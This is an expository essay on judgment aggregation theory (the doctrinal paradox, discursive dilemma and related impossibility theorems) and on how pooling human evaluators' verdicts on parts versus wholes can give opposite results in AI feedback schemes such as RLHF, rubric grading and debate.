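# Premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation of human judgments in AI oversight

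## The doctrinal paradox and the splitting of human judgment in AI oversight

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' answers to connected questions into one set of answers. Legal scholars started the field in the 1980s with a puzzle about courts, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists later took it up. It matters for AI oversight because people often cannot judge an AI system's output all at once. Researchers and developers then ask them about parts of the output and compute a verdict on the whole from their answers. The puzzle about courts shows that this verdict can be the opposite of the one the same people would give if asked about the whole output directly.

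The standard example is a contract dispute, which the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, put before an imaginary court of three judges. Legal doctrine settles how the questions connect: the defendant is liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. The judges see the case like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
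|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the doctrine correctly and none changes sides, yet the ruling depends entirely on how the court counts their votes. If it counts votes on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts votes on each issue first, two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, so the doctrine makes the defendant liable. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) includes a table with the same pattern, with "Y / N" in the bottom right corner, one letter for each way of counting.

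This happens because the majorities on two questions can have only a minority of judges in common. Judges 1 and 3 find a valid contract and judges 2 and 3 find a breach, so only judge 3 finds both.

The same thing happens when any one of several faults is enough to decide the outcome. In 1986 Kornhauser and Sager described a criminal appeal in which the defendant argues that the police coerced the confession and that the court chose the jury improperly. Either ground would overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails two to one, so a court that votes ground by ground lets the conviction stand, although two of its three judges think the trial was unfair.

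A few terms let us apply this to other settings. A *part verdict* is an evaluator's answer to one sub-question, such as whether a valid contract existed. A *direct verdict* is a judgment of the whole, by one evaluator or by a group. (The theory's terms are premise and conclusion.) The *connection rule* states which part verdicts make the whole acceptable; in the court case, this rule is the legal doctrine. A *derived verdict* is the result of applying the connection rule to the part verdicts. In a *premise-based procedure*, the group settles each sub-question first and then derives its verdict on the whole. In a *conclusion-based procedure*, each evaluator judges the whole, and the group combines only those direct verdicts.

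The *agenda* is the set of questions that the evaluators answer. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, defines it as a set of propositions that contains the negation of each of its members, so that a "no" is a judgment too. If v stands for "the contract was valid", b for "there was a breach" and d for "the defendant is liable", the agenda is {v, ¬v, b, ¬b, d, ¬d}, where ¬ means "not". The connection rule d ↔ (v ∧ b), "d if and only if v and b", is then a fixed constraint. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, instead places the rule on the agenda as a further proposition, which the judges may accept or reject. This makes little difference for the court, since all three judges accept the doctrine. It matters more for questions of value, where evaluators may differ over what makes an answer acceptable.

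### From courts to groups in general

Kornhauser gave the puzzle its first name, the doctrinal paradox, in 1992. According to *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French mathematician Poisson had described a problem with the same structure in 1837, as had the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Legal scholars treated the paradox as a choice between two voting methods. Kornhauser and Sager held that neither method is always superior. They advised judges facing the paradox to discuss it openly and take a "metavote" on which method to use, considering, for example, whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are.

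In 2001 the political philosopher Philip Pettit renamed the problem the *discursive dilemma*, in which consistent evaluators produce majority part verdicts that contradict their majority direct verdict. Mongin distinguishes two changes in Pettit's version. It extends the problem from courts to any group that deliberates, whatever its subject, and it shifts the emphasis from the clash between two methods to the contradiction among the propositions that the group accepts. In the court example, those propositions are v, b, d ↔ (v ∧ b) and ¬d, which cannot all be true together. In this form, it no longer matters which propositions count as premises and which as the conclusion, so a theorist can ask whether a group's answers to any set of connected questions are consistent.

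Pettit and the political theorist Christian List built the first formal theory on this basis. Some of the examples in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) resemble the court case. In one, a promotions committee has to decide whether a candidate has the formal qualifications, has enough experience and will work well with colleagues, and then whether to promote the candidate. The questions can also come up at different times. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on the answer, and the new majority may contradict them.

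List and Pettit see a conflict between two reasonable demands. The group's view on each question should respond to what its members think about that question, and the group's views should be consistent with one another. A group that insists on consistency will sometimes have to overrule a majority of its members. The premise-based procedure overrules the majority on the conclusion, but List and Pettit point out that a group could equally keep the majority's conclusion and give up one of the premises.

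Their paper then proves that no procedure sharing a short list of majority voting's features can guarantee consistent results, so the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. One of those features, *independence*, recurs throughout the later theory. It requires that the group's answer to a question depend only on the evaluators' answers to that question. Voting separately on contract, breach and liability satisfies independence, but the premise-based procedure violates it because the court's answer on liability then depends on the judges' votes about contract and breach, and not on their votes about liability.

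Pettit favoured the premise-based procedure because he wanted groups to stand by their reasons. Kornhauser and Sager replied that in a paradoxical case a group can be coherent about its reasons or its outcomes but not both, and that anyone who ranks one above the other must justify doing so. The disagreement persists, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) includes the premise-based procedure among the current proposals for groups that must judge quantities as well as yes-or-no questions.

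The doctrinal paradox cannot arise with a single judge because, as Mongin remarks, the premise-based and conclusion-based methods then coincide. A single evaluator who weighs several criteria faces a different difficulty, which comes from Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting.

### Why AI oversight splits judgments

The most common way of training AI systems on human opinion, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses only direct verdicts. An evaluator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much it predicts people would like them. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. The method relies on people recognising acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell out what makes it acceptable, an asymmetry that Halpern,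 Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

That only helps where evaluators can take in what they are judging. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that some questions are too intricate for people to follow or too long to show them in full. Nobody can judge a fifty-thousand-line program by reading it through once, but a competent programmer can tell whether a single function matches its description. Splitting the judgment also gives the developer more information than a preference alone. If an evaluator reports only that the second answer is better than the first, the developer does not learn whether the first was factually wrong or merely rude.

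Four schemes split the work or give the evaluator help with it.

In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by giving sub-questions to AI assistants and combining their answers, and developers train the next assistant to reproduce the result. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and point out each other's mistakes, and a human judge decides who won. In *recursive reward modelling*, developers train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, and the assistants then help people evaluate a more capable system. In *rubric grading*, a person or a model checks an output against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted. The total score is usually the weighted sum of the marks, which is called *additive scoring*.

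| Scheme | What people judge | Where the verdicts come together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preference comparison | Whole outputs, side by side | Across people, in the reward model |
| Rubric grading | Each criterion | In a formula, usually a weighted sum |
| Amplification | Sub-questions, or the assembly of their answers | Step by step, on the way from the sub-questions up to the whole |
| Debate | The points that the debaters contest | In the judge's decision about the winner |
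| Recursive reward modelling | The whole output, with assistants' reports on its parts | In each evaluator's own mind, then across people in the reward model |

Plain preference comparison is a conclusion-based procedure. Rubric grading becomes premise-based when several people mark each criterion and the developer pools their marks before applying the formula. Recursive reward modelling resembles the court that votes on liability alone, because each evaluator draws on the parts but the group combines only their verdicts on the whole. Amplification is harder to place because different people (or models that imitate them) may handle different sub-questions, an arrangement known in the theory as the *distributed premise-based procedure*.

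### One piece of advice and three evaluators

The court has a close counterpart in AI oversight. Suppose a woman with failing eyesight tells an AI system that she wants to stay in her own home as long as she can, and asks what she should do. The system explains how her condition is likely to progress, suggests some changes to the house, and ends by recommending that she look at sheltered flats. Three evaluators must judge whether this advice is acceptable. They agree on the connection rule that advice is acceptable if and only if it is accurate (a) and respects the person's wishes (b).

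Evaluator 1 finds nothing wrong with it. Evaluator 2 accepts the medical facts but thinks the last paragraph dismisses what she asked for. Evaluator 3 reads that paragraph as an option she is free to ignore, but objects that the system has understated how fast she will lose her sight.

| | Accurate (a)? | Respects her wishes (b)? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
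| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A developer using the premise-based procedure records that the advice is accurate and respectful, and therefore acceptable, while one using the conclusion-based procedure records that two of the three evaluators reject it. If these records are used as training data, the first developer rewards the system for an answer that the second penalises, even though both relied on the same opinions.

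Additive scoring reduces the contrast but does not remove it. If advice earns one point for accuracy and one for respect, the evaluators' totals are 2, 1 and 1. The average is two thirds of the available points, but only one third of the evaluators would accept the advice. Part of this gap arises because the formula gives half credit to advice that meets only one requirement, while the evaluators' own rule gives it none.

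The developer could save effort by giving each question to only one evaluator. If evaluator 2 checks accuracy and evaluator 3 checks respect, both answer yes, and the derived verdict is that the advice is acceptable, even though each of them would have rejected it. If they swap questions, both answer no, and the derived verdict is rejection. Of the six ways to assign the two questions to different evaluators, three lead to acceptance and three to rejection. The records would contain no sign of a conflict in any of the six cases, because nobody gave a direct verdict.

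The example shows only that the conflict is possible. The conflict requires a particular pattern of disagreement, and we cannot infer from one example how often real evaluators disagree in that way. We also cannot infer which developer is right. Evaluators 2 and 3 both reject the advice, but each thinks the other's objection is mistaken, and a majority rejects each objection. One can read this as two people independently finding the advice unacceptable, or as two objections that both failed.

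### What alignment research has taken from social choice

Judgment aggregation is a branch of social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences and judgments combine into collective ones. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have used social choice theory mainly to handle people's disagreements about whole outputs.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues shows how far this work has come. Its starting point is that a reward model which learns from people who disagree is, in effect, a voting rule. To find out which one, the survey considers an ideal case in which the developer knows what share of people would prefer each answer to each other answer, and the model can give any answer any score. The standard training method then ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores, after a voting rule from the eighteenth century. In this setting the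 Borda score of an answer y is

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)],

the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to an alternative y′ drawn at random from the candidates. Answers that most people find tolerable do well by this measure, and answers that divide people do badly. If the developer first reduces each comparison to a bare majority label, a different rule results, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The survey goes on to near-duplicate answers, reward models of limited flexibility, sparse data and methods that do without a single score. Comparisons between whole answers are the raw material almost throughout, so the procedures it analyses are conclusion-based ones. It has no section on oversight that splits the judgment. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, likewise links the classical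 voting theorems to the training of language models.

The position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, comes closer to the problem of parts and wholes. It is about who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. It cites List and Pettit's result once, as an example of how naive aggregation can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. Later it sketches a design in which ethical principles take the place of voters. Each respondent ranks several AI answers and justifies the ranking by how well each answer satisfies a fixed list of principles. The AI system then learns to rate answers by each principle separately and to combine those ratings into an overall one.

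In the court example's terms, respondents would give verdicts both on the parts and directly on the whole, and the system would have to learn the rule connecting them. This might prevent some conflicts, because the developer could compare the combined rating with people's actual rankings. Conitzer and colleagues do not discuss whether the combined rating and the rankings would agree, nor do they discuss amplification or debate.

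*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes *moral aggregation*, which combines the morally relevant features of an option into an evaluation of it, from *social aggregation*, which combines the views of different people. In its running example, a content moderation system must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up has two features in its favour, since the picture is in the public domain and is a historical document, but the child's nakedness counts against it. If an option needs two favourable features to be permissible, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single unfavourable feature rules an option out, neither option is. The facts are the same in both cases, and the verdicts differ only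 because of the connection rule, which determines how features make an option permissible. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that developers cannot escape such choices by polling people, because polling only moves the choices somewhere less visible.

Their distinction shows exactly where the discursive dilemma arises, although they do not discuss it. When people judge whole outputs, each evaluator does the moral aggregation first, and the social aggregation follows. A premise-based procedure reverses the order by pooling people's views on each feature and then weighing the features once for everyone. For the woman's question about her eyesight, the first order leads to rejecting the advice and the second to accepting it.

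## How far the derived and the direct verdict can diverge

When three evaluators judged the advice to the woman with failing eyesight on two criteria, at least one of them agreed with the derived verdict. With a third criterion, it can happen that none of them agrees with it. Suppose the evaluators also want the advice to be clear, and accept it only if it meets all three criteria. Each evaluator thinks the advice fails one criterion, a different one in each case.

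| | Accurate? | Respects her wishes? | Clear? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every criterion passes by two to one, so a developer who uses the premise-based procedure accepts advice that all three evaluators reject. List and Pettit describe the same pattern in an employee-owned company. The workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these conditions, so a majority accepts each condition even though every worker opposes giving up the pay rise.

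Evaluators can unanimously reject an output that wins a majority on every criterion only if there are at least three criteria. Let n evaluators judge k criteria, all of which the output must meet. If every evaluator rejects the output, each has marked at least one criterion "no", so there are at least n "no" marks in total. If every criterion still wins a majority, each has fewer than n/2 "no" marks, so there are fewer than kn/2 in total. Both can hold only if n < kn/2, which means k > 2.

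The proof assumes that every evaluator judges every criterion. When a developer gives each criterion to a different person, two criteria are enough, as in the original example, where evaluators 2 and 3 each checked one criterion. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) shows that merely giving experts different weights on different criteria often has the same effect.

With more criteria, each one can pass by a wide margin even when the output fails overall. If twenty evaluators judge twenty criteria and each rejects a different one, every criterion passes by 19 to 1, but the output as a whole fails by 20 to 0. A developer who saw only the votes on each criterion would think the output nearly perfect.

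As in the criminal appeal, the conflict is reversed when any one of several faults is enough. Suppose moderators block an output if it contains dangerous instructions, private data or a threat. If each of three moderators finds a different one of these faults, they vote two to one that each fault is absent. The derived verdict is therefore to release the output, although all three would have blocked it. This case is equivalent to the first, because "block it if it has any of these faults" means the same as "release it only if it has none of them".

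The connection rule also determines which way the two verdicts can conflict. Under an "and" rule, anyone who accepts the whole accepts every part, so a majority for the whole guarantees a majority for each part. The premise-based procedure therefore never rejects an output that most evaluators accept, though it can accept one that most of them reject. This makes it always at least as lenient as a direct vote when a safety check releases only faultless outputs.

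### Thresholds that protect a unanimous verdict

Nehring regards overturning a unanimous verdict as more serious than the ordinary discursive dilemma. In the ordinary case, one might expect a group's decision to change when it attends to reasons. Overturning a unanimous verdict violates the Pareto principle, a basic norm of economics that a group should choose an outcome all its members prefer. One of his examples is a journal that publishes papers only if they are valid, novel and interesting. Three referees may all recommend rejection even though a majority of them affirms each criterion, and the editor must then decide whether to follow their recommendations or the majority judgments on the criteria.

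Under an "and" rule with k criteria, the group never accepts an output that everyone rejects if each criterion needs the approval of more than 1 − 1/k of the evaluators to pass. With n evaluators, each criterion that passes has fewer than n/k "no" marks. If all k criteria pass, they have fewer than n "no" marks in total, so at least one evaluator has found no fault. The threshold is two thirds for three criteria and 95% for twenty. However, with this threshold an output can fail even though most evaluators accept it. Suppose there are three criteria, and three of five evaluators find the advice faultless while the other two think it inaccurate. Accuracy then gets 60% of the votes, which is less than two thirds, so the output fails.

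Other connection rules have no such fix. Suppose an answer passes if it has at least two of four merits. Three evaluators all credit it with the first merit, and each credits it with one other merit that the others don't. All three would pass it, but only the first merit gets a majority, so the derived verdict is a fail. The developer could lower the threshold so that a single vote establishes a merit. But then, if each evaluator credited an answer with only one merit, and each chose a different one, the answer would pass with three merits even though every evaluator would fail it.

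Suppose a rule requires L of k criteria, and a criterion passes when more than a share q of the evaluators accept it. Under Nehring's general conditions, unanimous rejections are safe from being overturned only if q is at least 1 − 1/L, and unanimous acceptances only if q is at most 1/(k − L + 1). These conditions conflict when the rule requires two of four criteria, because q would have to be at least a half and at most a third. Using different thresholds for different criteria does not help. Nehring proves that if k is at least 4 and L lies strictly between 1 and k, every method of settling the criteria one by one can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one evaluator dictates the result. The same is true of any rule with five or more criteria in which meeting another criterion never turns an acceptance into a rejection and no single criterion is necessary or sufficient.

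A rubric with ten equal points and a pass mark of seven is a rule of this kind. But additive scoring can avoid the problem if the developer averages the evaluators' marks without first turning them into majority verdicts. If every evaluator's total leads to the same verdict, the average total leads to it too.

The Pareto principle rules out overturning a unanimous verdict. Nehring finds it compelling where the members of a group share an interest in the outcome, but weak where they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. By that test, the objection to overturning a unanimous verdict is stronger when users grade advice meant for themselves than when hired evaluators apply a developer's standard.

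### How often the verdicts conflict

When the list of criteria is long, the two verdicts can diverge even if evaluators are satisfied with almost everything. Suppose an output must meet twenty criteria, and each evaluator accepts each criterion with probability 0.9, independently of the other criteria and the other evaluators. One evaluator then accepts the whole with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. In a panel of three, a majority accepts the whole about 4% of the time, while all twenty criteria win majorities about 57% of the time. With eleven evaluators, the figures are below 0.1% and above 99%. A bigger panel makes the outcome of each procedure more predictable, so in this example the direct verdict is almost always to reject the output and the derived verdict is almost always to accept it.

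How far the two verdicts diverge depends heavily on the assumption that an evaluator's judgments of different criteria are independent. If each evaluator accepts either all the criteria or none, a single evaluator accepts the whole 90% of the time and the two procedures always agree. If every evaluator instead rejects exactly two of the twenty criteria, picked at random, each criterion still has a 90% chance of being accepted by each evaluator, but no evaluator ever accepts the whole.

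List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often the derived and direct verdicts conflict under the two-criterion "and" rule. An evaluator can accept both criteria, only the first, only the second, or neither. A panel of three produces a conflict only when one evaluator accepts both criteria, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. If all four patterns are equally likely, each of the six ways to assign these three patterns to the evaluators has probability 1/64, so the chance of a conflict is 6/64, or about 9%. In List's calculations for larger panels, the result depends strongly on the probabilities of the four patterns. The column headings below give these probabilities as percentages, in the order listed above.

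| Evaluators | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| 11 | 22% | 24% | 62% | 30% |
| 31 | 25% | 29% | 91% | 28% |
| 101 | 25% | 34% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 54% | almost 100% | 0.1% |

The reason is the law of large numbers. The bigger the panel, the more closely it resembles the population its members come from. If more than half of that population accepts each criterion and fewer than half accept both, the probability of a conflict approaches 1 as the panel grows. If any of these inequalities is reversed, it approaches 0. The case of equal chances is exactly on the boundary. Each criterion has an even chance of winning, so both win a quarter of the time, but a large panel almost never has a majority that accepts both. Near the boundary, small shifts in the population change the probability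 greatly. If 49% of people accept both criteria and 20% accept each one alone, a panel of 1,501 has a conflict with probability 78%. If 51% accept both, the probability is 22%.

List also extends the model to k criteria, which evaluators accept independently, each with the same probability p above one half. If pᵏ is below one half, the probability of a conflict approaches 1 as the panel grows. To avoid this, p must exceed about 0.71 for two criteria, 0.79 for three, 0.93 for ten and 0.97 for twenty.

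These results come from a model, and List offers little evidence about real groups. His best case comes from a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California, in which voters passed two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of the voters in the sample had voted for that combination. The case shows that majorities on separate questions can produce a combined position that almost nobody holds, though it was not a discursive dilemma, because nobody held a vote on the package. List also points out that groups can have the conflict without noticing it. A developer who uses only one of the two procedures will not see a contradiction, even if the other would often have given the opposite answer.

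### Disagreements that do no harm

With two required criteria, the conflict can arise only if some evaluators accept both criteria, some accept only the first and some accept only the second. If nobody accepts only the first criterion, for instance, everyone who accepts it also accepts the whole, so a majority for the first criterion is also a majority for the whole. This is a special case of a result by Dietrich and List, which Endriss (2016) explains in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*. The result concerns sets of answers that are contradictory but become consistent if any one answer is removed. Majority voting gives consistent verdicts if every such set with more than one member contains two answers that no single evaluator gives together.

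*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives a simpler condition, called *unidimensional alignment*. It holds if we can line the evaluators up so that, on every question, those who answer "yes" all stand on one side of those who answer "no". With an odd number of evaluators, the middle one is then on the winning side of every vote, because a majority that starts from one end of the line must include the middle evaluator. The group's answers are the same as the middle evaluator's, and therefore consistent. With an even number, the group adopts the answers on which the two middle evaluators agree and ties on the other questions.

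Evaluators who differ only in strictness meet this condition. Suppose the first judges the advice both accurate and respectful, the second judges it only accurate, and the third judges it neither. The majority verdicts then match the second evaluator's: the advice is accurate, disrespectful and unacceptable. The evaluators in the original example cannot be placed on such a line. Evaluator 3 is alone on accuracy, evaluator 2 on respect and evaluator 1 on the whole, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line. The derived and direct verdicts may therefore diverge when evaluators are strict about different things, but not when some are simply stricter than others.

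A central bank board can vote on the interest rate itself, or on the facts and forecasts from which the rate follows. Claussen and Røisland (2010), in *The discursive dilemma in monetary policy*, find that under majority voting the two methods can conflict if members disagree about at least two premises, or if the relation between a premise and the decision is non-monotonic, meaning that the decision does not move in one direction as the premise rises. The derived and direct verdicts therefore also agree when members disagree about only one premise and the model is monotonic. For yes-or-no questions, suppose evaluators agree on everything except whether the advice is clear. If the overall verdict depends on clarity, a vote on clarity is the same as a vote on the whole, and if it does not, everyone gives the same verdict.

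The derived and direct verdicts can conflict even with a single criterion if the relation between the rating and acceptability is non-monotonic. Suppose three evaluators rate the warmth of an answer from 1 (cold) to 5 (gushing), and all agree that only a 3 is acceptable. If they rate it 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3, so the derived verdict is that the answer is acceptable, but two of the three evaluators reject it.

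### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. Under certain conditions, their theorem applies to every agenda that includes two separate propositions p and q, their conjunction "p and q", and the negations of all three.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of evaluators' judgments, so long as each evaluator is consistent and answers every question.
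- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if evaluators swap their sets of answers, so nobody has more influence than anyone else.
- *Systematicity*: independence holds, and the group's answer depends on the evaluators' answers in the same way for every question, which is *neutrality*. If two propositions have the same supporters, the group accepts both or neither.
- *Collective rationality*: the group answers every question, and its answers are consistent.

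No procedure meets all of these conditions, as Endriss shows in a short proof. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept both or neither of any two propositions with equally many supporters. Let n be odd and at least 3. Suppose (n − 1)/2 evaluators accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and the remaining (n − 3)/2 accept neither. Then p and q each have (n + 1)/2 supporters. The conjunction "p and q" has (n − 1)/2, so its negation also has (n + 1)/2. The group must therefore accept all three of p, q and "not both", or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", since it has to answer every question, and these are also contradictory.

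For n = 3, this is the pattern of the original advice example. With an even number of evaluators, a single tie is enough. If half accept p and half reject it, p and "not p" have equal support, and the group would have to accept both or neither.

Many aggregation procedures remain available, but each breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, interprets impossibility results to mean that there are too many ways to aggregate rather than none, and that the difficulty is choosing among methods that give different answers. Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. List calls it demanding, because a group may have good reason to treat its premises differently from its conclusion.

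### When the parts fix the verdict on the whole

Later theorists asked what happens if the group drops neutrality but keeps independence. Their results matter most for *truth-functional* agendas, where the answers on the parts always determine the answer on the whole. Any rubric with a fixed connection rule creates such an agenda.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, require independence and that more support for a proposition never makes the group drop it. They also require that every consistent set of answers be a possible result. Under some connection rules, only dictatorship meets these requirements. Other procedures also meet them if exactly one combination of answers on the parts makes the whole acceptable, or exactly one makes it unacceptable, as with plain "and" and "or" rules. These other procedures are all oligarchies, in which a fixed set of evaluators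 must agree before the group departs from a default answer. For an "and" rule, the default is "no" to everything.

If the developer also wants to treat all evaluators equally, the only remaining procedure is a unanimity rule, under which the group accepts a proposition only if every evaluator does. This rule gives consistent answers in the original advice example. However, the group would judge the advice inaccurate, disrespectful and unacceptable, even though two thirds of its members think it accurate and two thirds think it respectful.

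A slightly more complex connection rule removes even this option. Suppose advice is acceptable if it is accurate and either follows the woman's wishes or explains why it departs from them. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, three make the advice acceptable and five do not, so by Nehring and Puppe's theorem only a dictatorship remains. This result depends on requiring independence for the whole. If the group only wants to avoid overturning unanimous verdicts, it can use majority votes on these three parts, which will never do so.

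Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, study groups that take yes-or-no positions on issues when only some combinations of positions are allowed. As Endriss presents their theorem, independence and respect for unanimity force dictatorship exactly when the agenda has two properties. The more important one is that the agenda is *totally blocked*, which means that we can get from any answer to any other by steps in which one answer, together with some others, forces the next. The other property, a technical one, is that some minimal contradiction becomes consistent when we reverse an even number of its members.

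The first property explains the difference between the two advice rules. Under the plain "and" rule, a "no" can force another "no" but never a "yes". If the advice is unacceptable and accurate, it must be disrespectful, and only further rejections can follow, so the agenda is not totally blocked. Under the richer rule, if the advice is acceptable but does not follow the woman's wishes, it must explain why. Here a "no" forces a "yes", which makes the agenda totally blocked. Mongin treats Dokow and Holzman's theorem as one of three versions of the field's "canonical theorem".

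Groups have more freedom in how they aggregate judgments when the premises do not always determine the conclusion. In *Justifiable Group Choice* (Nehring and Puppe 2009), an editor considers correctness necessary for publication, and correctness with originality sufficient, but lets referees decide whether to recommend a paper that is correct but unoriginal. We can treat the advice in the same way. Inaccurate advice is unacceptable, accurate and respectful advice is acceptable, and evaluators decide for themselves whether accurate but disrespectful advice is acceptable. The group then decides by majority vote whether the advice is accurate and whether it is acceptable, and calls it respectful only if every evaluator does.

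The group's answers cannot contradict each other. Anyone who accepts the advice as a whole also finds it accurate, so the group never accepts the advice without finding it accurate. If everyone finds the advice respectful, anyone who also finds it accurate must accept it, so the group cannot find it accurate and still reject it. In the original example, the group finds the advice accurate, disrespectful and unacceptable, and these answers are now consistent. The drawback is that any single evaluator can prevent the group from calling the advice respectful.

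### What each way out gives up

The premise-based procedure gives up independence over the full set of questions. It also gives up neutrality, since it treats premises and conclusions differently. There is a case for treating them differently. Nehring doubts that independence makes sense for a conclusion that the premises already determine, and Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, accordingly impose independence and respect for unanimity only on the premises.

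However, the procedure gives evaluators a reason to misreport. In the original example, evaluator 2 thinks the advice is accurate but unacceptable, and the derived verdict accepts it. If she marks it inaccurate, the group finds it inaccurate by two to one and rejects it, as she wanted. Endriss gives a similar example and presents a general result by Dietrich and List. They show that evaluators who want the group's answers to match their own on as many questions as possible gain nothing by misreporting if the procedure is independent and added support for an answer never causes the group to reject it.

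Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group forms no collective view on the parts, so the reasons for its decision stay private, as List notes. Asking the three evaluators in the opening table for their reasons afterwards would not settle what the developer should repair, because a majority disputes each fault.

A group can also avoid contradiction by leaving questions unanswered. Endriss reports that majority-style voting is consistent on any agenda if every proposition, including every negation, needs a large enough supermajority. For an "and" rule with k criteria, the share must be more than k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two criteria and about 95% for twenty. In the original example, accuracy, respect and the rejection of the whole each have exactly two thirds, so none of them passes and the group reaches no verdict on any question.

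Under *distance-based rules*, the group picks the consistent set of answers closest to the evaluators' answers taken together. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ. The original example has four consistent sets. The table gives their distances from the answers of evaluator 1 (yes, yes, yes), evaluator 2 (yes, no, no) and evaluator 3 (no, yes, no).

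| Accurate, respectful, acceptable | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets of answers tie for first place, each matching one evaluator's view. The rule excludes only the position that the advice fails on both counts. The advice is accepted in one of the tied sets and rejected in the other two, so the tie-breaking rule determines the verdict. Endriss describes a variant that starts from the majority answers (yes, yes, no) and moves to the nearest consistent set. This variant produces the same tie, because changing any one of the three answers restores consistency.

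The method does better on the table with three criteria. Each evaluator's own set of answers has a total distance of 4, while "yes" to everything has a total of 6. The three evaluators' sets still tie, but they differ only on which criterion the advice fails. All three reject the advice, so the method preserves the unanimous verdict.

Distance-based rules also give up independence, and they can be slow to compute. Endriss reports that finding the closest set is NP-hard in general, whereas a computer can apply the premise-based procedure quickly. This hardly matters for a rubric of twenty criteria, which has only about a million combinations to check.

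## Evaluators who agree on the parts and disagree on the whole

Every result so far assumes that all the evaluators use the same connection rule. That suits a court, where the same legal doctrine binds every judge, and a mathematical proof, which everyone accepts only if every step is valid. Questions of value have no such shared rule. Two people can agree that an answer is honest and blunt but disagree about whether it is good, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

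Suppose three new evaluators read the advice to the woman with failing eyesight. They all think that the medical facts are right and that the last paragraph disregards her wish to stay at home.

| | Accurate? | Respects her wishes? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |

Evaluator 1 thinks that advice must respect the person's wishes. The other two think that accurate advice on a serious matter can be acceptable even if it doesn't. If the developer's rubric requires both accuracy and respect, the derived verdict is to reject the advice, although two of the three evaluators accept it.

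The majority's three answers are consistent with one another and conflict only with the developer's rule, so this is not a discursive dilemma. The conflict can arise with a single evaluator, since applying the rubric to evaluator 2's verdicts on the parts gives the opposite of her direct verdict. Better sub-questions on accuracy and respect would not resolve the conflict, because nobody disputes the answers.

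The developer could add the connection rule to the agenda, as Mongin does, and let the evaluators vote on it. In this example "accuracy is enough" might win by two to one, and the derived verdict would then match the direct one. But three evaluators can hold three different rules, none of which has a majority.

### Miller's theorem

*Judgment Aggregation and Subjective Decision-Making* (Miller, 2008) models a group that judges several premises and one conclusion, and whose members may reason from the premises to the conclusion in different ways. Miller proved that such a group's decisions generally cannot be described consistently at the level of the group alone. Only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee that the group's decision is consistent with its supporting reasons, and only for a small class of ways of reasoning.

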